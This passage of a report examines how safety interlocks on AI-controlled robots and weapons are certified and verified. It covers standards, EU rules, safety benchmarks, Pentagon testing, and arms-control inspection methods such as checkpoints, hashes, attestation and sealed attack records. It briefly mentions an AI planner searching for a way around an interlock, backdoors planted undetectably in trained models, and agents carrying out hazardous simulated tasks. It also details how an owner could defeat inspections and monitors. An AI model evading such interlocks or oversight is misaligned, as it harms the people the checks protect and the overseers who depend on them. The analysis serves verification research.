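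The calculation also leaves out software errors. Programs don't wear out, and the standards prescribe how engineers must specify, write, review and test them rather than assigning them a failure rate. A rating of level d therefore means that random hardware failures should be rarer than one in a million hours and that the programmers followed a suitable process. It doesn't mean anyone has measured how often the whole robot fails to stop.

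### Robots, guards and machines that fall over

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation around it. The 2011 edition generally required level d with two channels, so that a single fault couldn't disable a safety function. Its 2025 replacement spells out requirements for individual safety functions, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share their workspace with people, and covers cyberattacks that could make a robot dangerous. ISO 3691-4 also applies to the warehouse robot, because its wheeled base is a driverless industrial truck.

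None of this helps if workers tape down the switch on a guard, as the German surveys found they often do. ISO 14119, last revised in 2024, covers the devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard. Under the standard, designers must consider why a worker would want to defeat the device and remove the reason if they can, for instance by adding a slow mode for adjusting the machine with the guard open. They can also place the switch out of reach, fasten it with screws that ordinary tools don't fit, or have the control system check that the switch changes state when it should.

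Another option is a coded switch that responds only to its own matching key. A device counts as highly coded if its key has more than 1,000 possible variations, so a spare key from another machine won't work. A determined worker can still unscrew the key from the guard and leave it in the switch.

Robots that balance on two legs or two wheels don't fit these standards well, because cutting the power makes them fall. ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively control their stability. It has to define a safe stop for such machines. If the robot has to lower itself to the floor first, its balancing software, motors and battery must all keep working during the emergency, so the trusted part must include them. The alternative is to keep people farther away. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone at least 1.7 metres from its feet when it topples,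 so the separation must be at least that much plus the distance the robot needs to stop walking. Until ISO finishes the standard, manufacturers have to justify their own solutions, and certifiers may reasonably disagree about them.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The original date was 14 January, but a correction changed it, according to the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions. Some official notices give the earlier date, including an October 2026 notice from Cyprus's labour inspectorate, carried in Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*. A Northern Ireland Assembly note on how the rules will apply there gives 20 January.

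The regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to identify the safety software installed on it and must collect evidence when anyone changes that software. It must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. For the warehouse robot, these requirements would make it much harder for a maintenance contractor to weaken the stopping rule without leaving a trace.

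The regulation also sets rules for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The manufacturer must set limits in advance, and neither the machine nor its operator may change the safety function beyond them, even while the machine is learning. An outside body must also assess these functions before sale, whereas manufacturers may assess many ordinary machines themselves. The wording leaves room for argument about whether these rules cover a neural network that stops learning before it leaves the factory, since its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves.

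According to the Cypriot notice, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to repeat the approval process. This addresses the problem of outdated approvals, although someone still has to decide which software updates are substantial.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Lawmakers wanted simpler rules specific to the sector, according to the passage quoted by EUROGIP. The European Commission must write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

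Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this leaves a gap. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The AI Act has specific duties, on data governance for example, that the Machinery Regulation does not yet have. The objection is fair, but the gap is narrower than it sounds, because the rules on corruption and self-evolving safety functions will apply from January 2027. The AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products would not have applied before August 2028, because the same law postponed them.

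The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, so the patrol drone needs none of this evidence to enter service.

### Scoring robots run by large models

Certification works best for a function that engineers can define exactly, such as stopping within a certain distance. It is less useful when a robot has to identify less clearly defined hazards, such as bleach in a drinking glass. Researchers use benchmarks to test this kind of judgment in the large models that control some robots.

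Google DeepMind released a benchmark called ASIMOV in 2025. Its questions come from hospital records of injuries and from images of scenes a robot might encounter. A model judges whether an action or instruction is acceptable, and the benchmark compares its answers with people's. The developers also generated "constitutions", lists of rules for the model to follow. With the best of these, a model agreed with people in 84.3 per cent of cases, more than with no constitution or a human-written one. A second version, released later that year, added videos and questions about a robot's physical limits.

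At 84.3 per cent agreement, people would reject almost one answer in six. The benchmark concentrates on difficult situations that may be rare in a warehouse, so this doesn't mean a robot would act dangerously one time in six, and nobody can convert the score into failures per hour to compare it with performance level d. Even after a perfect score on 1,000 questions, the error rate could be up to 0.3 per cent on similar questions and higher on unfamiliar ones. Newer models may score higher without removing these problems.

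A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a correct movement. A model may answer that a robot shouldn't carry a knife towards a child and still fail to detect the child. SafeAgentBench, another benchmark, comes closer to testing behaviour by giving AI agents household tasks in a simulator, some of them hazardous. In its published results, even the most cautious agent refused only about 10 per cent of the detailed hazardous tasks. But the simulator doesn't model objects slipping, and the agents don't control a real robot's joints.

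Benchmarks are useful for comparing models and for finding dangers that an interlock should handle. They can't show that a robot will obey a constraint when breaking it would help with the task, unless the questions create that conflict. A better test would offer the robot a large reward for breaking the rule, vary the reward, and check whether violations increase, which they shouldn't if the interlock works.

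### Testing autonomous weapons in the United States

The US military tests a weapon in two main stages. Developmental testing helps engineers find and fix problems, while operational testing checks whether typical users can fight with the weapon in realistic conditions. Both provide evidence for the senior approvals that directive 3000.09 requires for most autonomous weapons.

The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that no single method can provide enough evidence, and that an autonomous system can encounter too many situations to test them all. It recommends combining simulation, formal analysis, tests with operators, live trials and a monitor that blocks unsafe actions during missions, but does not claim that these methods guarantee success. It also says that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, which is the problem the consent formula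 was meant to solve.

For operational testing, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see. The set must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must also examine whether users can predict the system's actions and react to unexpected ones. After the weapon enters service, they must help monitor it for changes in performance, and a new sensor or data source may require another evaluation.

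The manual, as issued in December 2024, focuses on systems that learn from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI on the grounds that test procedures for them were too immature. The exclusion is awkward because the manual would cover the patrol drone's image recognition but not a planner trained to maximise the number of trucks destroyed, which is the component most likely to search for a way around the interlock.

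Someone certifying a warehouse robot can compare its safety stop with a published failure rate, while the manual leaves each weapons programme to choose measures suited to its own mission. That flexibility makes sense for a department that buys everything from submarines to small drones, but it means an outsider can't tell how reliable an interlock is from the fact that it passed the tests.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recently questioned officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, and four said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible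 AI. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample, but without monitoring, a fault that appears only after an update could go unnoticed.

### A smaller test office

Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an air-defence gun failed its tests. The office's head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to the defence secretary and Congress. The military services run the tests, and the office oversees them on important programmes.

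In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members. His Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not affect safety.

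Sources give different figures for the size of the cut. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) includes a table whose entries add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Defense One put the earlier workforce at 94. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites GAO's briefing slides for a fall from 126 posts to 30. In the area that covers air warfare, GAO's table shows a drop from 14 posts to 4, then a rise to 6.

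CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that the Pentagon also ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses did for the office. The institute managed the office's raw test data, and staff told GAO they had trouble accessing the data for about two months. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO says several factors contributed to the decision to reduce it.

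The congressional letter says GAO found that the smaller workforce increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Some staff had to take on more programmes or work outside their expertise. GAO was also concerned that the services might use faster purchasing routes to avoid operational testing. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of the about 110 programmes on one such route. The services still run their own tests, but a service that wants a drone quickly has less reason than an independent tester to look for a flaw that would delay it. None of this shows that a particular weapon is unsafe.

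By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the department defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money, while critics expect costly mistakes. The reports gave outsiders a regular account of defects that the Pentagon's own testers had found and that a manufacturer would rather have kept quiet. They could not have proved to a rival that the patrol drone's interlock worked, because the drone's owner wrote them.

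## Inspecting another state's weapon and detecting later changes

A rival that distrusts the owner's test reports could ask to examine the patrol drone itself. No inspection finds every violation, so the two states first have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate, and for how long.

### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze's test requires inspectors to expose a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. In 1988 he told the US Senate that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that William Colby, a former CIA director, conceded at the Senate's hearings that the Soviets could hide a few missiles but said they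 couldn't hide an effective military force.

Some of Nitze's colleagues wanted a stricter standard. They argued that the United States should also detect violations with no military importance, because it would suffer politically if the Soviet Union seemed free to break treaties. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two standards looked much the same once officials had to defend an actual treaty.

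Random inspections are worthwhile under Nitze's test. Suppose the patrol drone's owner has 1,000 of them and secretly makes 100 autonomous. If inspectors choose 30 at random and can recognise a converted drone, the chance that they pick no converted drones is about 0.9³⁰, or 4 per cent. If the owner converts only five, the inspectors will miss all of them 86 per cent of the time, but five drones are unlikely to decide a war.

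Timing is a much bigger problem:

time to detect + time to respond < time for the cheater to benefit

Suppose the rival needs three months to strengthen its defences. If a radio update can convert all 1,000 drones in an afternoon, no schedule of visits can give the rival enough warning. If a technician needs four hours to rebuild each drone's firing circuit, 20 technicians need 25 working days. That is still less than three months, but inspectors who came every fortnight might catch the work in progress. The value of inspection therefore depends partly on how long the owner needs to convert the weapons.

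### The case that inspection fails

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. An inspector would have to rule out every place the option could be, including encrypted files and any software the owner might load later. The patrol drone might need only one added instruction, connecting "target found" to "fire", to attack autonomously.

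The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was also pessimistic. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* describes arms control of AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable". NSCAI opposed a global ban, so the difficulty of verification suited its argument. But it also urged the Departments of Defense and Energy to develop technology that could reassure other countries about a weapon without revealing sensitive details. NSCAI was describing the tools available in 2021, while Gubrud and Altmann's objection applies to software in general, so better tools will not resolve it.

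Gubrud and Altmann do think a cheating state would struggle to hide the extensive trials under full autonomy that powerful autonomous weapons probably need. This is persuasive for a swarm meant to attack warships, but less so for the patrol drone, which already suggests targets to an operator every day. The owner could compare those suggestions with the operator's decisions to estimate how well the drone would perform alone, without running any trials that would arouse suspicion.

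### Verification zones and a checkpoint

Mittelsteadt thinks verification looks impossible because people treat a weapon as indivisible. A drone consists of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and firing, and only a few of them can fire the gun. He proposes that inspectors examine only those few. By analogy, he imagines that Apple would be far more willing to show an inspector the code for the iPhone's flashlight than the code for its operating system.

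An inspection of the patrol drone could go like this:

1. The two states agree on a verification zone, consisting of the gun, its firing circuit and the interlock. The owner lets inspectors examine the hardware and code in this zone.
2. Everything else, including the planner, the camera and the operating system, belongs to quarantine zones. Inspectors do not look inside these and assume that AI controls all of them.
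3. The inspectors trace every connection that enters the verification zone.
4. Every command that crosses the border has to pass through a checkpoint, a small program or circuit that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. The inspectors read its code and try to get forbidden commands past it.

The drone passes inspection if the only route to the gun starts at the operator's consent button, and fails if a quarantine zone could send a "fire" command, even if no AI has ever sent one. The inspectors are checking the non-interference requirement, under which the planner's output has no effect on the permit signal, so they don't have to find or understand the AI. The drone's interlock can serve as the checkpoint.

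The owner can keep its military radio secret if each consent message carries a digital signature that only the operator's key can produce. A radio in a quarantine zone could then delay or lose a message but not forge one.

Mittelsteadt also allows for mixed checkpoints, which would let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but block a command to fire. This leaves a gap for guns, because after the operator consents to a shot at a truck, the planner could swing the barrel towards a tractor before the gun fires. The checkpoint could lock the gun's aim at the moment of consent, but a truck at 50 kilometres per hour moves 14 metres in a second. To hit a moving target, the drone needs tracking software that keeps the gun on the object the operator approved, and that software then belongs in the verification zone.

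### Ways around the checkpoint

The proposal works best when the interlock has its own processor. If it shares one with the planner, a forbidden command may never cross a wire that an inspector could trace. A verified kernel such as seL4 can keep the two apart, but the kernel is the core of the operating system, which Mittelsteadt expects states to keep secret and would accept as a "black box". An ordinary operating system can alter any program it runs, so inspectors can't rely on this separation if the kernel is secret. The owner must either open the kernel to inspectors or give the interlock a separate chip.

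Hidden links are harder to exclude. A command could travel through a copper track between the layers of a circuit board, a tiny radio receiver, or pulses on a shared power cable. Inspectors can X-ray the board, compare it with the drawings, and measure the voltage on the firing circuit while the owner operates everything else. These checks would probably reveal a permanent second wire, but they could miss a link that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal. The owner might also bolt on a different gun mount after the inspectors leave. Building the interlock into the gun would make that swap slower and easier to notice.

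Mittelsteadt wants inspectors to trace commands to a human source, but they can only trace them to a button or a key. A computer in the control station could sign consent messages automatically, and the drone's checkpoint would accept every one. The verification zone therefore has to include the operator's console, with the signing key in a device that works only when a physical button is pressed. Even then, a small motor could press the button. The inspection can establish that every shot requires a consent message from that device, but not that a person made each decision.

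Some weapons have no separate firing system to inspect. A drone that attacks by diving into its target uses its steering as a weapon, and its planner has to control the steering. A checkpoint could keep the warhead from arming without consent, but a twenty-kilogram drone hitting at high speed can kill people even if the warhead doesn't explode.

Mittelsteadt concedes that current weapons are too interconnected for his scheme and that a checkpoint might slow them down. He would phase in the zones as states design new systems. For comparison, the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. A similar delay for drones would leave today's fleets outside the inspection system for most of their working lives.

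He also warns that opening a subsystem to inspectors increases the risk of cyberattack. For the drone, this risk seems manageable. Engineers usually design cryptographic systems to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the keys, and a well-designed interlock should likewise remain safe after someone reads 500 lines of its code.

### Looking for AI chips

Inspectors could look for the chips that run AI instead of examining the code. These chips carry out many calculations in parallel, often with less precise numbers, and keep memory close to the processor. Mittelsteadt argues that AI probably doesn't control a firing system that contains no such chip and has no connection to one. In 2021 he cited a McKinsey forecast that within five years 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be types used only for AI. He recommended the check as a quick first pass, but acknowledged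 that small drones might run AI on ordinary processors.

That exception now covers a great many weapons. Suppose a compact network for recognising vehicles needs a billion multiplications per picture, or 10 billion per second at ten pictures a second. An ordinary processor core that runs at 2 billion cycles per second and performs 16 multiplications per cycle can do about three times that many. Manufacturers also build AI circuits into general-purpose phone processors, so an inspector can't rely on finding a separate, labelled AI chip.

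The patrol drone exposes another weakness. It has a legitimate need for an AI chip, because it uses image recognition to suggest targets, and it could be turned into an autonomous weapon without adding a second AI chip. The version that fires after a ten-second countdown needs only a timer in its firing system, which can run on the cheapest chip available.

The check is still useful for enforcing the border of a verification zone. If the agreed interlock is a simple circuit with a small processor and 64 kilobytes of memory, an inspector who finds a powerful processor there has good reason to ask what it is for, and can ask the owner to replace it with something less capable. Two states could write a maximum size for the interlock's hardware into an agreement and measure the hardware against it.

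### What nuclear inspectors can measure

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The owner of a nuclear warhead can't turn off its neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent signal, because no physical measurement reveals what a model might do later. Methods for interpreting the inside of a neural network aren't yet mature enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

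Detailed radiation measurements can reveal how a state builds its warheads, so inspectors need a way to confirm that a container holds a warhead without learning its design. An information barrier does this with a detector and a small computer inside a sealed box. The computer compares the radiation with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

Britain and Norway began joint research on this problem in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegian participants played a country dismantling a nuclear weapon, and British participants played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon, which let the Norwegians take part without learning anything about real warheads. The two countries also jointly designed an information barrier.

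Joint design matters because the host fears that the box secretly records the full measurement, and the inspector fears that it shows green whatever it measures. One remedy is to build ten identical boxes, let the inspector choose one for the measurement, and let the inspector's engineers take the other nine apart. If the host has tampered with one box, the inspector has a one in ten chance of choosing it. If the host has tampered with two or more, the engineers will take apart at least one of them.

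An information barrier can't determine in general whether a drone's secret software contains an autonomous mode, because that would require the perfect checker that can't exist. But it could check whether the program in the interlock is identical to one that both states have approved. The checkpoint also lets inspectors physically measure whether the firing circuit has a voltage on it.

The nuclear record weakens the objection that states will never accept intrusive inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three types of agreement and finds no known major failure of the strongest widely used verification system in each. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons. Each of the three systems grew out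 of a weaker one. For instance, inspections designed mainly for declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, and governments strengthened the rules after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections.

A drone treaty could fail the way early nuclear inspections did. An owner might present 1,000 compliant drones and keep 300 others in an unmarked shed, where inspectors who examine only the declared fleet would miss them. Small drones are easier to hide than enrichment plants. States can also lose the political will to continue inspections. In the first 11 months of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia and Russia carried out 17 in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the treaty expired in February 2026.

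### Matching source code to the installed program

Suppose the owner agrees to open the interlock's 500 lines of source code. The inspectors read them, check the proof and find nothing wrong. The interlock's chip doesn't run source code, however. It runs machine code, which a compiler has produced from the source, so the inspectors still have to show that the program in the drone came from the text they read:

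1. Both states agree on the source code, the compiler and its settings.
2. Each state compiles the source on its own computers.
3. They compare the results, which should match in every bit.
4. The inspectors read the program out of the interlock's memory with their own equipment and compare it with the agreed version.

Two compilations of the same source code often differ, even without tampering, because compilers may insert the date, a folder name or a random number. Engineers can remove these differences, and many open-source projects have done so. They call the result a reproducible build.

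The compiler may insert hidden code. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly added a back door to a login program. It also added the code that did this to new versions of itself, so nobody would find it by reading the source code of either program. The two states could guard against this by using a compiler with a correctness proof, or by having engineers read the machine code. Reading machine code is slow, but feasible for a program of a few thousand instructions.

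Reading a chip's memory is also not fully reliable, because the chip itself outputs the contents, and a chip could be made to output the approved program while running another. Inspectors can remove some chips at random and examine them under a microscope, which destroys those chips but reduces the need to rely on the chips' own output.

None of this helps much with learned components. Two training runs on the same data often produce different models, and even an exact match would show only that the inspectors had the right file, not that it was harmless. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. A rival therefore has good reason to insist that the verification zone contain no learned components.

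### Hashes as a record of the code

The checks described so far establish what was in the drone on the day of the inspection. To detect later changes, inspectors can keep a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function calculates from the program. In Mittelsteadt's example, the widely used function SHA-256 reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different string. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the program, so inspectors can take the hash home without taking the owner's code.

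A cheater could try to prepare two programs with the same hash, a compliant one for the inspection and another to install later. With SHA-256, this would take about 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) attempts. At a billion trillion attempts per second, roughly the pace of the entire Bitcoin network, that would take about 11 billion years. Older functions have proved weaker. In 2017 researchers produced two documents with the same SHA-1 hash, so an agreement should let the parties replace a hash function before somebody breaks it.

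Mittelsteadt suggests fitting a weapon with a device that regularly calculates the hash of the weapon's code and broadcasts the result. This device is the weak point, because an owner who controls it can have it store the correct hash and keep broadcasting it after the code changes. Inspectors can prevent this by sending a new random number each time and requiring a hash of the number and the code together. But the weapon could still keep a copy of the approved program to calculate the answer while running a different one.

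One defence is to leave no room for the copy. Suppose the interlock has 64 kilobytes of memory and the approved program occupies 24. The inspectors fill the other 40 with random data and request a hash of the whole memory. A cheater who wants to add two kilobytes of new code has to overwrite two kilobytes of the program or the random data, and the hash comes out wrong. The inspectors also have to disconnect the interlock from other computers during the test, since one of them could store the missing data, so the test is practical on a workbench but not in a drone on patrol.

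The hash should also cover the interlock's settings and its list of operators' keys, because an owner could add the planner's key to that list without changing any code.

### Monitoring emissions

Electronic devices give off faint radio waves as they run programs. Mittelsteadt proposes attaching a sensor that learns the normal pattern of emissions after an inspection and signals any change. The sensor would not need access to the code, and the pattern would probably be too garbled to reveal it. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time.

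That figure doesn't apply directly to the drone. If the sensor checks once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000, it will produce 86 false alarms a day for each drone. Mittelsteadt notes that ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers can alter the emissions, and a military drone encounters many of these. Also, a malware detector looks for an intruder's program, while the drone's owner could design a change to resemble normal operation. For example, a neural network with new weights may perform the same sequence of multiplications as the old one.

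The interlock suits this kind of monitoring better than the whole drone does because it repeats a few simple steps. But the owner would have to accept a foreign sensor on its weapon, and might reasonably fear that the sensor was recording something else.

Mittelsteadt also considers scrambling code so that inspectors could store a working copy without understanding it. According to DARPA, the best techniques available when he wrote took about a day to crack.

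### Secure start-up and attestation

Secure boot prevents a device from running unapproved software. When the interlock's chip powers on, a small program that the manufacturer stored permanently in the chip checks the digital signature on the next program. If the signature is valid, that program starts and checks the one after it. If a thief loads altered software, the device will not start.

Secure start-up protects the patrol drone against hackers and rogue technicians, but it doesn't stop the owner from changing the software. The owner holds the key that signs approved software, so it can sign an autonomous version as easily as a safe one. Secure start-up by itself therefore gives a rival no assurance that the drone is running the safe version.

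Attestation deals with the owner differently, by making changes visible. A protected chip contains a private key that nobody should be able to extract, and a register R that starts at zero. Before each program starts, the chip updates the register:

new R = H(old R, H(program))

H is the hash function. The final value of R depends on which programs started and in what order, and software can't reset the register without restarting the device. An inspector then sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the number together with R, and the inspector compares R with the value that the approved programs should produce. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

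A correct answer shows that a chip with the right key started the right programs. It doesn't show that the chip is inside a drone, since the owner could leave an unmodified interlock on a laboratory bench and forward the inspector's questions to it. It also doesn't show that the gun cannot fire without the interlock. Someone has to connect the digital evidence to the physical weapon, for example by sealing the chip, the interlock and the firing circuit together in one housing.

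Inspectors have used seals for decades to show whether somebody has opened a container. A good seal has a random feature that is hard to copy, such as a pattern of reflective particles in clear plastic, which the inspector photographs and compares on the next visit. But a skilled person with enough time can defeat many seals, and a weapon's vibration or a crash may break a seal when nobody has tampered with it. Sealing only the interlock's housing lets the owner's mechanics clean the gun and change the engine without breaking the seal.

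Inspectors can check seals only when they visit, while attestation can provide daily reports. These reports could satisfy Nitze's test for software changes, but the owner may object that they reveal how many drones are working and perhaps where they are. Some drones will also fail to report for legitimate reasons. If 30 out of 1,000 are usually under repair, the owner could convert about that many and report them as broken. If 300 stopped reporting on the same day, that would be a clear warning, though it might also mean that a war had begun and the owner had switched off the reports.

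### Whose chip and whose keys

A signature from an attestation chip is worth only as much as the process that produced the chip. Each possible supplier leaves somebody with a reason to worry:

| Who makes the chip and installs its key | What the rival may fear | What the owner may fear |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | A copy of the key that can sign false reports | Little |
| The rival | Little | A hidden transmitter or a way to disable the gun |
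| A company in a third country | A secret deal with the owner | A secret deal with the rival |
| Both states together | A flaw that the owner's engineers know about | A flaw that the rival's engineers know about |

Joint production with random selection, as with the information barrier, is the most convincing arrangement, but it is expensive, and chips are much harder to examine than radiation detectors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, study similar measures for data centres with thousands of AI chips. They list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with security features inside chips. They also identify open research tasks, such as checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design, and expect that cheaters could get around the technical measures until this research makes substantial progress. An interlock needs a far simpler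 chip than a data centre does, which should make it easier to compare the chip with its design, but the drone's owner physically holds the chip and has years to attack it.

Baker and colleagues would combine technical measures with whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, some of which states could use now. For the drone, the usefulness of the non-technical methods depends on how many people know about the violation. Rebuilding 1,000 firing circuits involves technicians, suppliers and storekeepers, any of whom might talk, but a secret software update might involve only five loyal programmers.

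The two states also have to decide who may approve updates. The interlock could require a signature from each state before it accepts a new program. This would prevent secret changes but also give the rival a veto over repairs. If the owner's engineers discovered that the rival could forge consent messages, they would have to explain the flaw to the rival and ask its permission to fix it.

A less strict rule would let the owner install updates alone but make them impossible to hide. The attestation chip would report the new hash, and a counter that can't run backwards would show the change even if the owner later restored the old program. The owner would then have, say, a week to show inspectors the new source code. A week is a long time under Nitze's test, so the rival might start preparing its defences on the first day, and a routine repair could cause a crisis.

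The simplest solution is to put the interlock's program in read-only memory. Any change would then require new chips, which would again take several weeks for a large fleet. A serious bug would force the owner to recall every drone, so this makes sense only for a program short enough to prove correct in advance. The planner, on the other side of the checkpoint, could still change every month without a new inspection. This is the strongest practical argument for Mittelsteadt's zones, because most updates to a modern weapon will be to the parts he leaves in quarantine.

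### What a robot regulator could use now

The authority that judges the warehouse robot can check its software without a jointly made chip or the manufacturer's goodwill. Where the law lets it demand the safety controller's source code, it can compile the code and compare the result with the software on a robot it has bought anonymously. It can also require secure start-up and have robots in warehouses attest their safety software every morning. The Machinery Regulation will already require machines to identify that software.

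The regulator can also tolerate slower detection than a rival state can. If a manufacturer weakens the stopping rule in an update, people may get hurt before anybody notices, but the regulator can order a recall and impose a fine. A manufacturer that signs false reports risks losing its market, so it is reasonable to rely on a commercial security chip, whose maker has customers to lose and may have to answer to the same courts.

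Emission sensors would add little here, since the regulator can inspect the software directly. Seals on the safety controller are cheap and would help an investigator after an accident. However, locked software may keep the robot's buyer or an independent mechanic from repairing a machine whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The regulator could require the manufacturer to deposit its signing keys with a trustee, to be released if the manufacturer closes.

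Attestation won't detect a wire that a warehouse technician has connected across the relay to keep the motors running, because the safety software is still the approved version and its morning report is correct. To find the wire, the controller has to switch the relay off and measure whether the motors lose power, or an inspector has to open the cabinet.

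## Checking after an attack that a human was in control

Advance inspection and software attestation both leave room for a hidden autonomous mode, so Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks instead of weapons. Gubrud (2014) argues in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that states could verify that an accountable human decided on each use of force. The weapon's owner would keep a record of every attack, showing what the operator saw, what was ordered, who ordered it and when. An international body could ask for that record later.

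### Sealing the record

Gubrud and Altmann described the scheme in 2013, and Altmann developed it in 2024. It works like this:

1. A "black box" at the control console stores the video and data shown to the operator, a camera view of her hands and screen, her commands, and codes that identify her and her commander. The codes could be held in physical keys without which the weapon won't work.
2. A second black box on the weapon stores each shot or launch and its time.
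3. A computer calculates a hash of each record, and a "glass box" stores the hash with a time stamp. The glass box gets its name because its hardware and software are open for everyone to examine.
4. Immediately after the attack, the console's glass box sends its hash and time stamp to the weapon's glass box. Their arrival shows that the two were in contact.
5. The treaty body collects the hashes during periodic inspections and checks that the glass boxes are working. In the 2024 version, it could also download them from a national server. The full records stay with the owner.
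6. Months later, the treaty body requests certain records and checks them against the stored hashes.

Altmann would delay the checks because he thinks monitoring attacks as they happen would interfere with military operations and could give useful information to the enemy. He would wait until the data no longer matter to the fighting, though probably not much more than a year. He expects the equipment to be cheap, since armed forces already record their remote attacks and the hashing software is widely used. States could try the scheme before agreeing on a treaty if a trusted intermediary held the hashes.

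### An attack at three minutes past two

Suppose the patrol drone shoots at a pickup truck, and a witness later claims that it fired on its own. The two black boxes and the two glass boxes contain these times:

| Time | Event | Recorded at |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:20.0 | The picture of the truck reaches the operator's screen | Console |
| 14:03:58.1 | The operator consents, and the glass box stamps the hash | Console |
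| 14:03:58.7 | The interlock receives her consent and gives the permit signal | Drone |
| 14:03:59.2 | The gun fires, and the glass box stamps the shot | Drone |
| 14:04:00.0 | The console's hash and time stamp arrive | Drone |

Nine months later, the treaty body requests the record and finds that the hashes match. The operator had the picture for 98 seconds, and the gun fired 1.1 seconds after she consented. Gubrud and Altmann's main test is whether the console's time stamp is earlier than the weapon's, since an order given after a shot can't have caused it.

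That test depends on the accuracy of both clocks. If the drone's clock were two seconds slow, the record would show the shot at 14:03:57.2, and an attack the operator had properly ordered would look autonomous. If it were two seconds fast, the drone could fire 0.9 seconds before the operator consented and still produce the record above. Inspectors therefore have to test both clocks whenever they check the boxes.

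A second weakness is that the console's hash reaches the drone after the shot. Its arrival shows that the link was working at about that time, but not that the operator acted first. Designers could fix this by making the interlock wait for the hash before giving the permit signal. In Altmann's version, the record continues until shortly after the command, so the console would have to send one hash when the operator consents and another for the rest of the record. The glass box would then belong to the trusted part, and the owner would have one more device that could fail in battle.

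### How many records to check

The treaty body can't examine every attack in a war. Altmann would let it select records at random or investigate particular attacks that look suspicious. Suppose 2 per cent of attacks break the rule and the treaty body picks 100 records at random. The chance that it finds at least one breach is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

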